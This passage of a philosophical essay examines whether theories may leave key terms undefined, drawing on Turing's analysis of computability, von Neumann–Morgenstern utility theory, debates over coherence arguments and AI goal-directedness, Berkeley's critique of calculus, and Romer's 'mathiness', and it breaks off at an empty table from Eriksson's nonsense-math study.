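In 1963 the British philosopher Peter Strawson objected that anyone who answers a philosophical question with a scientific concept has changed the subject. He compared this to offering a textbook on physiology to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the workings of the human heart.

Pinder reconstructs the argument behind the joke with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say only one of them is wrong. So the plate is apparently neither warm nor cold, and the same reasoning would apply to anything else that feels different to different people. Strawson thought a philosopher should find the mistaken step and explain why it had seemed right. If we talk about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because the plate has the temperature a thermometer shows,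 whatever Jessica and Luke feel. But we still don't know what was wrong with the reasoning about warmth.

Strawson also considered exact concepts that stay much closer to the ordinary ones. He allowed that these could help, but thought they would play a minor part. To apply what we learn from them, we have to explain how they are like and unlike the ordinary concepts of warmth and cold. That requires describing the ordinary concepts accurately, and Strawson thought this description, rather than the exact concepts, solves the puzzle.

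Carnap replied that a natural language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some of them. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, a machine made for cutting them, and nobody accuses the bacteriologist of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly. Carnap also thought that many philosophical puzzles arise only from the imprecision of ordinary language, and he saw no loss if more precise language made them disappear.

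The philosopher Patrick Maher, whom Pinder follows here, found a flaw in the comparison. Strawson's philosopher is asking about the ordinary concept itself, whereas the bacteriologist had no question about the pocketknife. Carnap's reply works for the astronomers, who wanted to classify the objects around the Sun in a principled way rather than to understand the everyday idea of a planet, but it does not work for someone puzzled about the ordinary concept of warmth.

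So the strength of Strawson's objection depends on the theory's purpose. If researchers want to predict which way a mouse will turn, an exact substitute for "goal" may be all they need, even if nobody else would use the word that way. A theorem about that substitute is not yet enough, though, for researchers who want to know whether the mouse really wants the cheese.

Maher suggested that a theorist can keep both concepts and use the exact one to answer questions about the ordinary one. The theorist proves something about the exact concept. If the two concepts have agreed in other cases, the proof is some evidence that the result also holds for the ordinary concept. Better still, the theorist can translate the proof back into ordinary words and see whether it is still convincing. Pinder notes that Strawson's complaint about replacement does not apply here, because the theorist hasn't given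 up the ordinary concept.

### Staying close and learning something new

Similarity and fruitfulness can conflict. An exact concept that matches the old one perfectly seems to tell us nothing new, but if it doesn't match, whatever it tells us may be about something else. Dutilh Novaes and the philosopher Erich Reck call this the paradox of adequate formalization. It resembles an older puzzle about philosophical analysis, that a correct analysis of a concept should only repeat what the concept already contains. Carnap avoided the older puzzle by asking for similarity instead of identity, but the explicatum still had to be similar enough to concern the same subject.

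Dutilh Novaes and Reck also point out that explication can be repeated, with the concept produced in one round becoming the one to be replaced in the next. Their example is the history of deductive argument in ancient Greece. Members of Plato's Academy debated by questioning one another, and in the *Topics*, Aristotle turned this practice into a game with rules. He then defined a *syllogismos*, roughly a deductive argument, as an argument whose conclusion follows necessarily from what the speakers have laid down. This definition excluded induction, analogy and arguments from example, which the debaters had used regularly.

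Aristotle's *Prior Analytics* narrowed the subject further. In its formal system, an argument has two premises and a conclusion, and each of these has one of four forms: all A is B, no A is B, some A is B, or some A is not B. Some arguments don't fit the system even though their conclusions follow by necessity, such as "every horse is an animal, so whoever owns a horse owns an animal." But the restriction let Aristotle go through the possible pairs of premises and work out which of them yield a conclusion, which nobody could have done for debates in general. Modern logicians have made the system even more exact by writing it in their own notation.

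"Paradox" may be too strong a word for the conflict. An exact concept can match the old one in every case on which people already agreed and still be informative, because it may settle other cases or allow proofs that were impossible before. The zoologists' concept of fish departed from the old one in an agreed case, since it excluded whales, which people had been sure were fish. The definition of computability is the best example of an explication that was very informative but departed very little from the old concept.

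### "Effectively calculable" before 1936

Mathematicians had used methods of calculation for thousands of years before anyone defined what such a method is. For example, Euclid's method finds the largest number that divides both 84 and 30. Dividing 84 by 30 leaves 24, dividing 30 by 24 leaves 6, and dividing 24 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. The method takes no ingenuity, and it gives an answer for any two positive whole numbers in a finite number of steps. Mathematicians called a function effectively calculable if some method of this kind finds its value in every case.

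This informal understanding was enough as long as people were looking for methods, because they could recognise one when they saw it. But in 1928 Hilbert and his student Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method that would decide, for any formula of first-order logic, whether it is true under every interpretation. Proving that no such method exists would require ruling out every possible method, including those nobody had thought of, so mathematicians needed to know exactly what counts as a method.

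In about 1934, the American logician Alonzo Church suggested to Kurt Gödel that the effectively calculable functions are the ones that can be defined in the lambda calculus, a notation Church had invented for building functions out of other functions. Gödel found the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", according to a letter Church wrote in 1935. Gödel's only idea at the time was to leave effective calculability undefined, state axioms that expressed its generally accepted properties, and see what followed from them, which is the approach that critics of undefined terms object to.

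In lectures at Princeton in 1934, Gödel developed a suggestion by the French mathematician Jacques Herbrand instead of carrying out this plan, and defined the general recursive functions. One can derive the values of these functions from a set of equations by putting in numbers and replacing equals with equals. Two equations are enough for addition: x + 0 = x, and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. Gödel later said he had not been convinced at the time that his definition covered every possible calculation of this sort.

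Church published his proposal in 1936, with Gödel's recursive functions as the main definition. He argued that a calculation consists of steps, and that if every step is recursive, so is the whole. But he assumed that the steps are recursive, which anyone who doubted the definition would also have doubted.

### Turing's analysis of a person calculating

The English mathematician Alan Turing took another approach in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). He asked what a person can do while computing a number with pencil and paper. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations. Turing imagined this person writing symbols on squared paper, like a child's arithmetic book, and remarked that a single long strip of squares would do just as well. He then argued for several limits:

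- The person uses a finite number of different symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. The limit costs nothing, because the person can write symbols in a row, as we do with the digits of large numbers.
- The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once. Nobody can see at a glance whether two long rows of nines are equally long, so one has to compare them piece by piece.
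- Only a finite number of "states of mind" make a difference to the calculation.
- The symbols in view and the current state of mind determine what the person does next.
- The work consists of very simple steps. In each, the person changes at most one symbol, looks at squares no more than a fixed distance away, and may enter a new state of mind.

Turing set no limit on the amount of paper or the number of steps.

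The argument assumes only that the states of mind are finite in number and that, together with the symbols in view, they determine the next step. It uses nothing else about "state of mind", which seems to be just the kind of vague term that critics complain about. Turing also gave a version without states of mind, in which the person could stop after any step, leave a note explaining how to continue, and go away. Someone who found the note and the strip of paper could carry on, so a written note can replace a state of mind.

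A person who works within these limits is following a finite table of instructions, which a machine could follow too. For example, the table for adding one to a binary number needs only one state. The machine starts at the right-hand digit. If the digit is 1, the machine changes it to 0 and moves one square left. If the square contains 0 or is blank, the machine writes 1 and stops. Applied to 1011, which is eleven, this changes the last two digits to 0 and the 0 before them to 1. The result is 1100, which is twelve. A device that follows such a table is now called a Turing machine.

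A Turing machine can therefore calculate anything that a person can calculate within Turing's limits. The converse is easier to show, since a person can follow the machine's table. To reject the definition, a critic would have to name one of these limits that doesn't apply to someone calculating by fixed rules, whereas critics of Church's earlier definition had nothing so specific to dispute.

### Why Gödel was persuaded

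Church and his student Stephen Kleene had shown that the lambda calculus and the equations of Herbrand and Gödel define the same functions. Turing added an appendix to show that his machines compute these functions too. In 1936, Emil Post independently published a very similar analysis in the United States that describes a worker who moves along a row of boxes and marks them.

These results show that the class of functions does not depend on anyone's choice of notation. Mathematicians who began from such different ideas are unlikely to have arrived at the same functions by accident. But several definitions could agree and all leave out the same thing. Gödel knew that two of the definitions agreed before he read Turing, and he later wrote that only Turing's paper had completely convinced him. In 1964 he credited Turing with an analysis of what a mechanical procedure is, which the earlier definitions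 had not provided. That analysis justified Turing's definition, and therefore also the others, which had been proved equivalent to it.

Gödel also valued the definition because it does not depend on any particular formal system. In a 1946 lecture, he contrasted computability with provability. A stronger system of axioms can prove more theorems, but it does not make any more functions computable.

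Gödel did object, in a note from about 1972, that the human mind keeps developing, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. If he was right, people might be able to do more than carry out mechanical procedures, but Turing's account of those procedures could still be correct. The objection shows why it matters to clarify the explicandum informally. Turing's argument is convincing for calculation by fixed rules, but much less convincing for everything a mathematician's mind can do.

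### What the definition made it possible to prove

With an exact definition, mathematicians could prove that some problems have no method of solution. The best-known today is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given machine, started on a given input, will ever stop. Suppose a machine H always answers this correctly. We could then build a machine D that takes the description of any machine as input and uses H to check whether that machine would stop if it received its own description. If H answers yes, D runs forever, and if H answers no, D stops. Now give D its own description. If D stops, H answered that it wouldn't, and if D runs forever, H answered that it would stop. Either way, H is wrong, so no such machine exists.

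Turing also proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print the symbol 0. He then showed how to write, for any machine, a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine ever prints a 0. A method for deciding which formulas are provable would therefore also decide which machines print a 0. Since no machine can do that, no machine can carry out the method Hilbert and Ackermann had asked for. Church had reached the same conclusion slightly earlier with his own definition.

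The proofs are about machines and formal definitions. To conclude that no method of any kind exists, we also have to accept that a Turing machine could carry out every method of calculation. Post thought we should not call this a definition, because that would hide a claim about human limits that people should keep testing. Nobody has found a function that people can calculate by fixed rules but a Turing machine cannot.

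Turing's concept differs from the everyday one. A function counts as computable even if finding one of its values would take longer than the age of the universe, whereas in ordinary speech we would say nobody can calculate that. But mathematicians already ignored limits of time and paper when they asked whether a method existed, so the concept changed very little for their purposes.

In 1934 no one knew exactly what an effective method was, and Gödel would have agreed. But the notion was clear enough for Turing to argue about its limits, and his argument and the theorems that followed made it exact. Critics therefore can't settle whether "goal" and "agent" are clear enough for a similar argument just by pointing out that the words are vague. The answer depends on those two notions in particular.

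## What theorems add when preference is left undefined

Turing made "effectively calculable" exact mainly by arguing about what people do when they calculate, so his success doesn't show whether the critic is right that deduction neither adds to the content of an undefined term nor sharpens it. A better test is a theory that leaves its main term undefined and proves its results. The best developed example is the theory of preference in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It is also relevant to goals, since one way to explain a goal is as something an agent prefers to the alternatives.

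### Four axioms

The theory is about lotteries, which assign a fixed probability to each of several outcomes. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. A prize can also be another lottery, and the laws of probability then determine the overall chance of each outcome.

The primitive is a relation, ≽, between lotteries. "A ≽ B" means that the agent either prefers A to B or is indifferent between them. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the agent strictly prefers A. If both are true, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B. The lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise gives B is {pA, (1 − p)B}. For any lotteries A, B and C, the axioms are:

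- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then for some probability p, {pA, (1 − p)C} ~ B. Some gamble between the best and the worst of the three is just as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: for any p above 0, A ≽ B exactly when {pA, (1 − p)C} ≽ {pB, (1 − p)C}. Mixing the same chance of C into both lotteries does not change which one the agent prefers.

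None of this explains what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many economists have identified preferences with choices or dispositions to choose, while most philosophers think of them as judgments that explain choices. Some axioms are more plausible on one reading than on another. Completeness, for example, is automatic if preferences are choices, because an agent who has to choose will choose something, but it is doubtful if they are judgments, because someone may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty.

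Some people also reject continuity because they think no chance of death is small enough to accept for ten dollars. But according to the encyclopedia, the same people would probably risk crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

### From preferences to numbers

Suppose Nina prefers a week by the sea (A) to a week in the mountains (B), and prefers the mountains to a week at home (C). By continuity, some gamble between the sea and home is as good to her as the mountains. When we ask her, she says it is a 70% chance of the sea and a 30% chance of home. If we let u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

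This one answer determines Nina's preferences between lotteries we never asked her about. Let L be an even chance of the sea or home, and let M be a 60% chance of the mountains and a 40% chance of home. Independence lets us replace the mountains in M with the gamble she finds equally good. M is then equivalent to a 42% chance of the sea, because 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and a 58% chance of home. L and M now share a 42% chance of the sea and a 50% chance of home. They differ only in the remaining 8%, where L gives the sea and M gives home, so Nina must prefer L, again by independence.

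We can reach the same answer by calculating expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

This gives 0.5 for L and 0.42 for M. The same argument works for any lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, since each is equivalent to a lottery between the best outcome and the worst. So if an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) is at least as great as EU(M). Conversely, if there is such a function, the preferences satisfy the axioms. This is a representation theorem, which shows that anything satisfying certain axioms can be described by numbers of a certain kind. The description can be accurate even if Nina doesn't calculate anything or have numbers in her head.

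### Which statements about utility have a meaning

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. We could have given the sea 30 and home 20, and then the mountains would have had to get 27, which is 70% of the way from 20 to 30. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem includes the general result that if u represents an agent's preferences, another function u′ also represents them exactly when u′ = au + b for some numbers a > 0 and b. In this example, u′ = 10u + 20.

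We can therefore test whether a statement about utility has a definite meaning by checking whether it stays true when we change the scale. Statements about ratios of differences pass this test. On the first scale, the step from the mountains up to the sea is 0.3 and the step from home up to the mountains is 0.7, so the ratio is 3/7. On the second scale, the steps are 3 and 7, which gives the same ratio.

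"Twice as much utility" fails this test. Suppose Nina gives a week at her aunt's house a utility of 0.35 on the first scale. The mountains then have twice the utility of the aunt's house on that scale, but on the second scale the numbers are 27 and 23.5. Temperature works the same way. In Celsius, 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

Completeness and transitivity alone let us give higher numbers to better outcomes, but any numbers in the right order will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two 50/50 gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which seems to favour the first gamble. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the order of the outcomes, but the averages become 3 and 5, which seems to favour the second. Averages of such numbers therefore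 don't show which gamble is better. Making averages informative requires two more axioms, continuity and independence.

Comparisons between people fail too. Even if Tom has the same preferences as Nina, including the same 70%, he might not gain as much as she would from a week by the sea. She may find the sea wonderful and home unbearable, while he finds all three holidays rather dull.

As the critic said, the theorem excludes no models of the four axioms. But the premise that deduction doesn't sharpen anything is false in this case. Someone who said that one outcome had twice the utility of another could not tell whether this meant anything without the test that the proof provides.

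The critic can still say, largely correctly, that the theorem sharpened "utility", which the theory defines through preference, but left "prefers" undefined. The ratio of 3/7 only restates that Nina is indifferent at 70%. It may not measure how much she would enjoy each holiday. She might expect her enjoyment of the mountains to fall exactly halfway between the other two, but ask for better than even odds because she dislikes gambling.

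### The same proofs for a different subject

Leaving a term undefined can also let people apply old proofs to something new. In *Theory of Value* (1959), the economist Gérard Debreu gave an axiomatic account of markets. One of its main results is that, under certain assumptions, an equilibrium exists, meaning a set of prices at which every consumer chooses the best plan they can afford, every producer makes as much profit as possible, and supply equals demand for every commodity.

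Safra (2018) explains in *Contingent Commodities* that economists had developed this theory for a world without uncertainty. Kenneth Arrow, and then Debreu, extended it by reinterpreting a "commodity" as a good that the seller delivers only if a given event occurs. An umbrella tomorrow if it rains is then a different commodity from an umbrella tomorrow if the sun shines.

Suppose there are two goods, umbrellas and ice creams, and the weather will be either rainy or sunny. Each good counts as a separate commodity in each kind of weather, so there are four commodities. If an umbrella in the rain costs £2 and an ice cream in the sun costs £1, a plan to have one umbrella if it rains and two ice creams if it is sunny costs £4. The buyer pays today, whatever the weather turns out to be. The arithmetic would be the same for bread, milk, soap and coal. Debreu's proofs use only the fact that there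 is a finite list of commodities, each with a quantity and a price, so they apply to the new commodities without change and without any reference to probability.

The axioms, however, now make different claims. One of them implies that if a consumer finds two plans equally good, a plan halfway between them is at least as good as either. For ordinary goods, someone indifferent between ten loaves and ten pints of milk must be at least as happy with five of each. For the new commodities, someone indifferent between ten ice creams if it rains and ten if it is sunny must be at least as happy with five in either weather. A keen gambler might satisfy the axiom for bread and milk but not for ice cream. Debreu also acknowledged that hardly any markets of the kind he described exist.

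So the proofs gave economists a second theory with almost no extra work, but economists had to check again whether the axioms were true of its subject. The new interpretation came from Arrow and Debreu rather than from the proofs, though the proofs did show them how few properties a thing needs to count as a commodity.

### Describing outcomes more finely

Arrow and Debreu modeled uncertainty by treating umbrellas in the rain and umbrellas in the sun as different goods. When we distinguish the outcomes of a choice in the same way, the axioms of preference can stop ruling out any choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory also leaves "outcome" undefined, and it gives no rule for when two outcomes are the same.

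The French economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known challenge to independence in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets, of which one is drawn at random:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

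Many people prefer L2 to L1 but L3 to L4. L1 and L2 have the same prize in the last column, as do L3 and L4, so by independence that column should not affect either choice. Without it, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 is identical to L4. Anyone with both preferences therefore violates independence, and no utility function for money fits both choices. Neither preference looks strange on its own, and the conflict becomes clear only after working out what the axioms imply.

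People with these preferences can reply that winning nothing with L1 is a different outcome from winning nothing with L3, because with L1 they gave up a certain $2,400, while with L3 they were always likely to win nothing. If so, their choices no longer violate independence.

Such replies are sometimes clearly right. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells an example by the economist Amartya Sen. A guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple, but politely takes the small apple rather than the big one. These choices seem to violate transitivity, but they are consistent once each outcome includes the fruit left for the host. Taking the big apple and leaving a small one is then a different outcome from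 taking the big apple and leaving an orange.

The philosopher John Broome asked where this would end. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he describes a man called Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These circular preferences could cost him money. If he has a mountaineering trip, he will exchange it for Rome, exchange Rome for staying at home, and then pay a small sum to get the mountaineering trip back. Philosophers call this a money pump.

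Maurice answers that staying at home is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, but not when he could have gone to Rome. Staying at home therefore counts as two different outcomes, which makes four in all. He prefers home-instead-of-Rome to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home-instead-of-mountaineering, so his preferences are not circular.

Anyone can reconcile any circle of choices with transitivity by including what the agent turned down in the description of each outcome. Maurice's three choices then involve six outcomes, because staying home instead of going to Rome is a different outcome from staying home instead of taking the third holiday. Transitivity applies only when the same outcome appears in two comparisons, and here none does, so no choices Maurice makes between these three holidays could violate it. Mamou calls this the emptiness problem.

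Broome suggested two remedies. The first counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is not a good reason for a preference, then staying at home is a single outcome and Maurice's preferences are circular after all. The second lets him distinguish as many outcomes as he likes, but requires him to be indifferent between two of them unless some difference makes a preference rational. Under the same assumption about cowardice, he must be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, and his preferences are again circular.

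Both remedies need a view about which preferences are rational, and the axioms do not supply one. Broome used this point against followers of David Hume. Hume held that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched need not be unreasonable. In his 1993 essay *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome distinguished extreme Humeans, who think that no preferences are irrational, from moderate ones, who think that no single preference is irrational but some combinations are. A moderate Humean cannot say that Maurice is irrational to prefer one way of staying at home to the other. According to Broome, she must therefore accept any pattern of preferences between things that someone could actually choose, just as an extreme Humean does.

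The philosopher James Dreier tried to save the moderate view by asking what Maurice cares about. He has Maurice imagine a choice between mountaineering and home-instead-of-Rome. Nobody could offer him this choice, but if he would prefer to stay at home, he does care about what he turns down. If he just never noticed that his preferences form a circle, they are irrational. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she likes Rome even more. But she would feel homesick in Rome if she knew she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem just as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she fails Dreier's test because she would rather ski than stay at home in any circumstances.

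Dreier could add more imaginary choices to the test until it covered Mauricette too. Mamou thinks this would ask too much of Mauricette and still would not explain which features of the outcomes matter to her. In Mamou's view, decision theory assumes that somebody has already described the choice to include everything relevant to the agent, and a separate theory would have to explain which descriptions include everything relevant.

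### Utility over whole histories

The most detailed description of an outcome is a complete history of everything that happens. If outcomes are histories, any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. To show this, we can describe the behaviour as a rule that fixes what a system does next, given everything that has happened so far. We then assign utility 1 to every history in which the system always follows the rule, and 0 to all other histories. Following the rule gives an expected utility of 1, the highest possible.

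For example, suppose a mouse turns left on odd days and right on even days, wherever the cheese is. The mouse maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the histories in which it does exactly this and 0 to all others, and we can construct a utility function for a stone in the same way.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still has content, because its axioms are about preferences between all lotteries, including lotteries over histories, and someone's judgments about those could violate independence. But we can only observe what an agent does in the one history that occurs. If we offer the agent a lottery, the offer becomes part of that history, so its response can never conflict with a utility function of this kind.

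The result became important in a dispute about whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Some people had argued that they will, because inconsistent preferences expose an agent to losses like Maurice's. On this argument, a very capable system would avoid such losses, so its preferences would satisfy the axioms and it would act as if it were maximising expected utility. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected to the final step, from maximising utility to having a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out Shah's argument in two premises. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

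According to that comment, the argument is technically sound but overlooks an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. The research group AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, likewise accepts that consistency is compatible with any behaviour. Grace (2021) argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, taking "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. As the title indicates, though, her claim is about a force that pushes systems towards such behaviour. A system could be under pressure to develop goals even if having none would violate no axiom.

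The original argument left out an assumption that the money pump needs, which is that Maurice would rather keep his money than pay for trades that return him to where he started. If he enjoys the exchanges and thinks they are worth the price, he has lost nothing by his own standards. To show that a system will avoid such losses, we have to assume that it cares about money or some other ordinary outcome, which is already close to assuming that it has a goal.

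### Restricting the outcomes

The theory regains its content if we fix a list of outcomes on which utility can depend, and keep the list short enough that the same outcome comes up in many choices. Suppose a mouse reaches a fork on each of ten days, and each day there is cheese at the end of one arm. It can make these turns in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. If outcomes are whole histories, each of the 1,024 is the best possible for some utility function. Suppose instead that the only outcomes are eating the cheese and not eating it, that the mouse knows where the cheese is, and that its preference doesn't change. Then it must go to the cheese every day if it prefers eating it and avoid it every day if it prefers not to, so a strict preference is compatible with only 2 of the 1,024 ways.

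We also have to rule out indifference. A mouse that doesn't care whether it eats the cheese may turn in either direction each day, so even with the short list it could behave in any of the 1,024 ways.

It is harder to say which list is right. Letting utility depend only on the state of the world at a single moment would exclude the mouse's habit of alternating between left and right, but it would also exclude some goals that people have. Someone who wants to walk a whole coastal path would not be satisfied to reach the far end by bus, even if nobody could later tell the difference.

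Facts about how an agent came to exist may suggest a better list of what utility can depend on. Natural selection favours mice that eat well and have many offspring, but the exact order in which a mouse twitches its whiskers doesn't affect selection. If utility can depend only on differences that affected selection, no utility function will single out one sequence of twitches from others equally good for survival. This restriction makes the claim that a mouse maximises utility much more informative, but the added information comes from biology.

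The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two sources for a restriction. Normative restrictions, such as Broome's, exclude distinctions that an agent could not reasonably care about. Empirical restrictions select the description that best combines simplicity with fit to all of the agent's attitudes. A third response is to impose no restriction and accept that nobody can fail to maximise utility. The theory then organises a description of what an agent wants and believes, rather than setting a standard that the agent could fail to meet. On this view, we learn nothing about a mouse from the fact that it maximises some utility function, but we may learn a lot if a very simple one fits.

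The difficulty is much like Newman's objection to Russell, that a relation with any given structure can be found on any collection of the right size. An axiom that utility depends only on "relevant" outcomes would help no more than restricting the relations to "natural" ones did there, because neither word is defined.

We can, however, connect "outcome" to something we can check. Suppose the mouse ignores the cheese on the fourth day, and an experimenter explains that eating cheese when hungry and eating it when full are different outcomes. If the experimenter makes this up after the mouse turns away, the explanation is no better than Maurice's reply could be. But if "full" means having eaten within the last two hours, the experimenter can feed the mouse shortly before offering it cheese on the eleventh day and predict that it will ignore the cheese again. That prediction could be wrong.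 It depends on the two-hour rule, which the axioms of preference did not supply.

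## Whether definitions must be settled before the mathematics

Critics of undefined terms want theorists to settle their definitions before developing any mathematics. Turing's work fits this rule, since his proofs depended on an exact definition of a method. Frege thought that mathematicians should analyse their concepts before using them in proofs. But Hilbert developed his geometry without defining a point, and von Neumann and Morgenstern proved their utility theorem without defining preference. One way to judge the rule is to look at what happened when people broke it.

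### Berkeley's objection to the calculus

In the late seventeenth century, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently developed calculus, a method for finding the slopes of curves and rates of change. Both reasoned about extremely small increases without clearly explaining what these were. In *The Analyst* (1734), the Irish philosopher George Berkeley addressed an "infidel mathematician" who rejected religion because of its mysteries, and argued that mathematicians themselves accepted worse ones.

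Suppose we want to know how fast x² grows compared with x. Let x increase by a small amount, o. Then x² becomes x² + 2xo + o², an increase of 2xo + o². Dividing this by the increase in x gives 2x + o. In Newton's method, we then let o vanish, which leaves 2x. When x is 3, for example, x² is growing six times as fast as x.

Berkeley objected that o has to be something when we divide by it and nothing when we drop it. If o were nothing from the start, neither quantity would increase and there would be nothing to compare. If o is something, the answer is 2x + o, not 2x. He allowed mathematicians to replace any supposition with its opposite, but they would then have to start again and give up whatever they had derived from the first, including the expression 2x.

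He did not dispute the answers, so he had to explain how bad reasoning could produce them. He argued that two mistakes cancel out, and he showed this for the tangent to a parabola. On the curve y² = x, the tangent at the point (4, 2) slopes down to the left until it meets the x-axis. The correct distance from there to (4, 0), the point on the axis directly below (4, 2), is 8.

When x increases by 5, from 4 to 9, y increases by 1, from 2 to 3, and the tangent rises by 1.25. By similar triangles, the distance we want is the starting value of y times the increase in x, divided by the rise of the tangent, or 2 × 5 ÷ 1.25 = 8. Mathematicians treated the curve as straight over a tiny step, so they used the rise of the curve in place of the rise of the tangent. Here that makes the rise too small by 0.25. But they calculated the rise of the curve with a rule that ignores the square of the rise. The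 exact equation is 4 × rise + rise² = 5, which gives a rise of 1, while the rule gives 4 × rise = 5, or a rise of 1.25. That makes the rise too large by 0.25, so the two errors cancel and the final answer is correct.

The step in this example is 5, so the small size of the ignored quantity can't explain why the answer is right. Berkeley concluded that mathematicians did not know why their method worked, and so had arrived "though not at Science, yet at Truth". He also thought their notation hid the problem, because it is easy to write dx, ddx, dddx and so on without end, but much harder to say what these symbols stand for.

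### What was wrong with the undefined increase

*Leibniz's Infinitesimals* (2012) separates two complaints that readers of Berkeley often treat as one. The first is that nobody can form an idea of an infinitely small quantity, which depends on Berkeley's view that meaningful expressions refer to perceptions. The second is that mathematicians begin the proof by assuming that o is not zero and then, halfway through, assume that it is. Only the first is an objection to an undefined term, since the two assumptions about o would contradict each other however well it was defined.

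It also follows that someone could remove the contradiction without defining o. According to *Ten Misconceptions from the History of Analysis and Their Debunking* (2012), Leibniz had the means to do this. He discarded the increase under a separate rule, the law of homogeneity, instead of treating it as zero. The law lets us drop a quantity that is infinitely small compared with the one it is added to. On this reading, we may write 2x in place of 2x + o, although the two are never equal. *Leibniz's Laws of Continuity and Homogeneity* (2012) adds that mathematicians could later turn Leibniz's rules into exact principles. In the 1960s, the logician Abraham Robinson built a consistent system of numbers that includes infinitely small ones. In this system, every finite number has exactly one ordinary number infinitely close to it, and rounding 2x + o to that ordinary number gives 2x.

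Historians disagree about how much credit Berkeley deserves. Robinson himself praised Berkeley's criticism as a brilliant exposure of inconsistencies, while *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) finds circular reasoning in Berkeley's own calculation for the curve y = x². But even if Leibniz's rules were consistent, the argument Berkeley took from Newton contains only an instruction to let the increases vanish, with no rule for what may remain afterwards.

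Ruthenis recounts a similar failure in chemistry in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Many materials, such as wood, lose weight when they burn, which suggested that phlogiston has positive weight, but metals gain weight, which suggested that its weight is negative. Chemists could see the problem without defining phlogiston, by looking for one rule about its weight that covered both wood and metal.

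Berkeley's best argument therefore supports a weaker demand than the critics' rule. Someone who leaves a term undefined should state their assumptions about it and keep to them throughout the proof.

### Equations with loose ties to words

Some theories are consistent but leave readers unsure how the symbols relate to the subject. The economist Paul Romer called this "mathiness" in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015). Like good theory, mathiness combines words with symbols, but it connects them so loosely that a writer can slip from a statement about the symbols to a different statement about the world.

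Romer's good example is the word "capital" in Robert Solow's 1956 theory of growth. Solow connected the word to a variable in his equations, to figures in national accounts, and to machines and buildings that anyone could see. Romer's bad example is "location" in a 2010 paper by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott, who used it as the name of a new input to production. Economists already had exact theories of location, but these used quite different equations, so their meaning of the word did not carry over. Romer thought the new equations did not give the word a new meaning either.

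Writers have a motive to add mathematics their argument doesn't need, since it can make their work seem deep. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) reports that an experienced researcher told one of its authors, then early in a PhD, that a paper needed more equations. Another author admits to having discussed a piece of probability theory that had little to do with the algorithm in the paper but might have made the work seem deep. The article also warns that vague definitions can hide problems in a theory, and that apparent technical depth can make weak arguments in the text look stronger.

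Kimmo Eriksson, who had moved from pure mathematics to social science, suspected that readers in his new field were too easily impressed by equations. To test this, he recruited 200 American adults through an online labour market for *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012). All reported having a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and experience of reading research. Each participant read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food-sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research in each from 0 to 100.

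Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. It announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation adapted from a paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else that the symbols could have stood for. On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points above the other, but the difference depended on their field:

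| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
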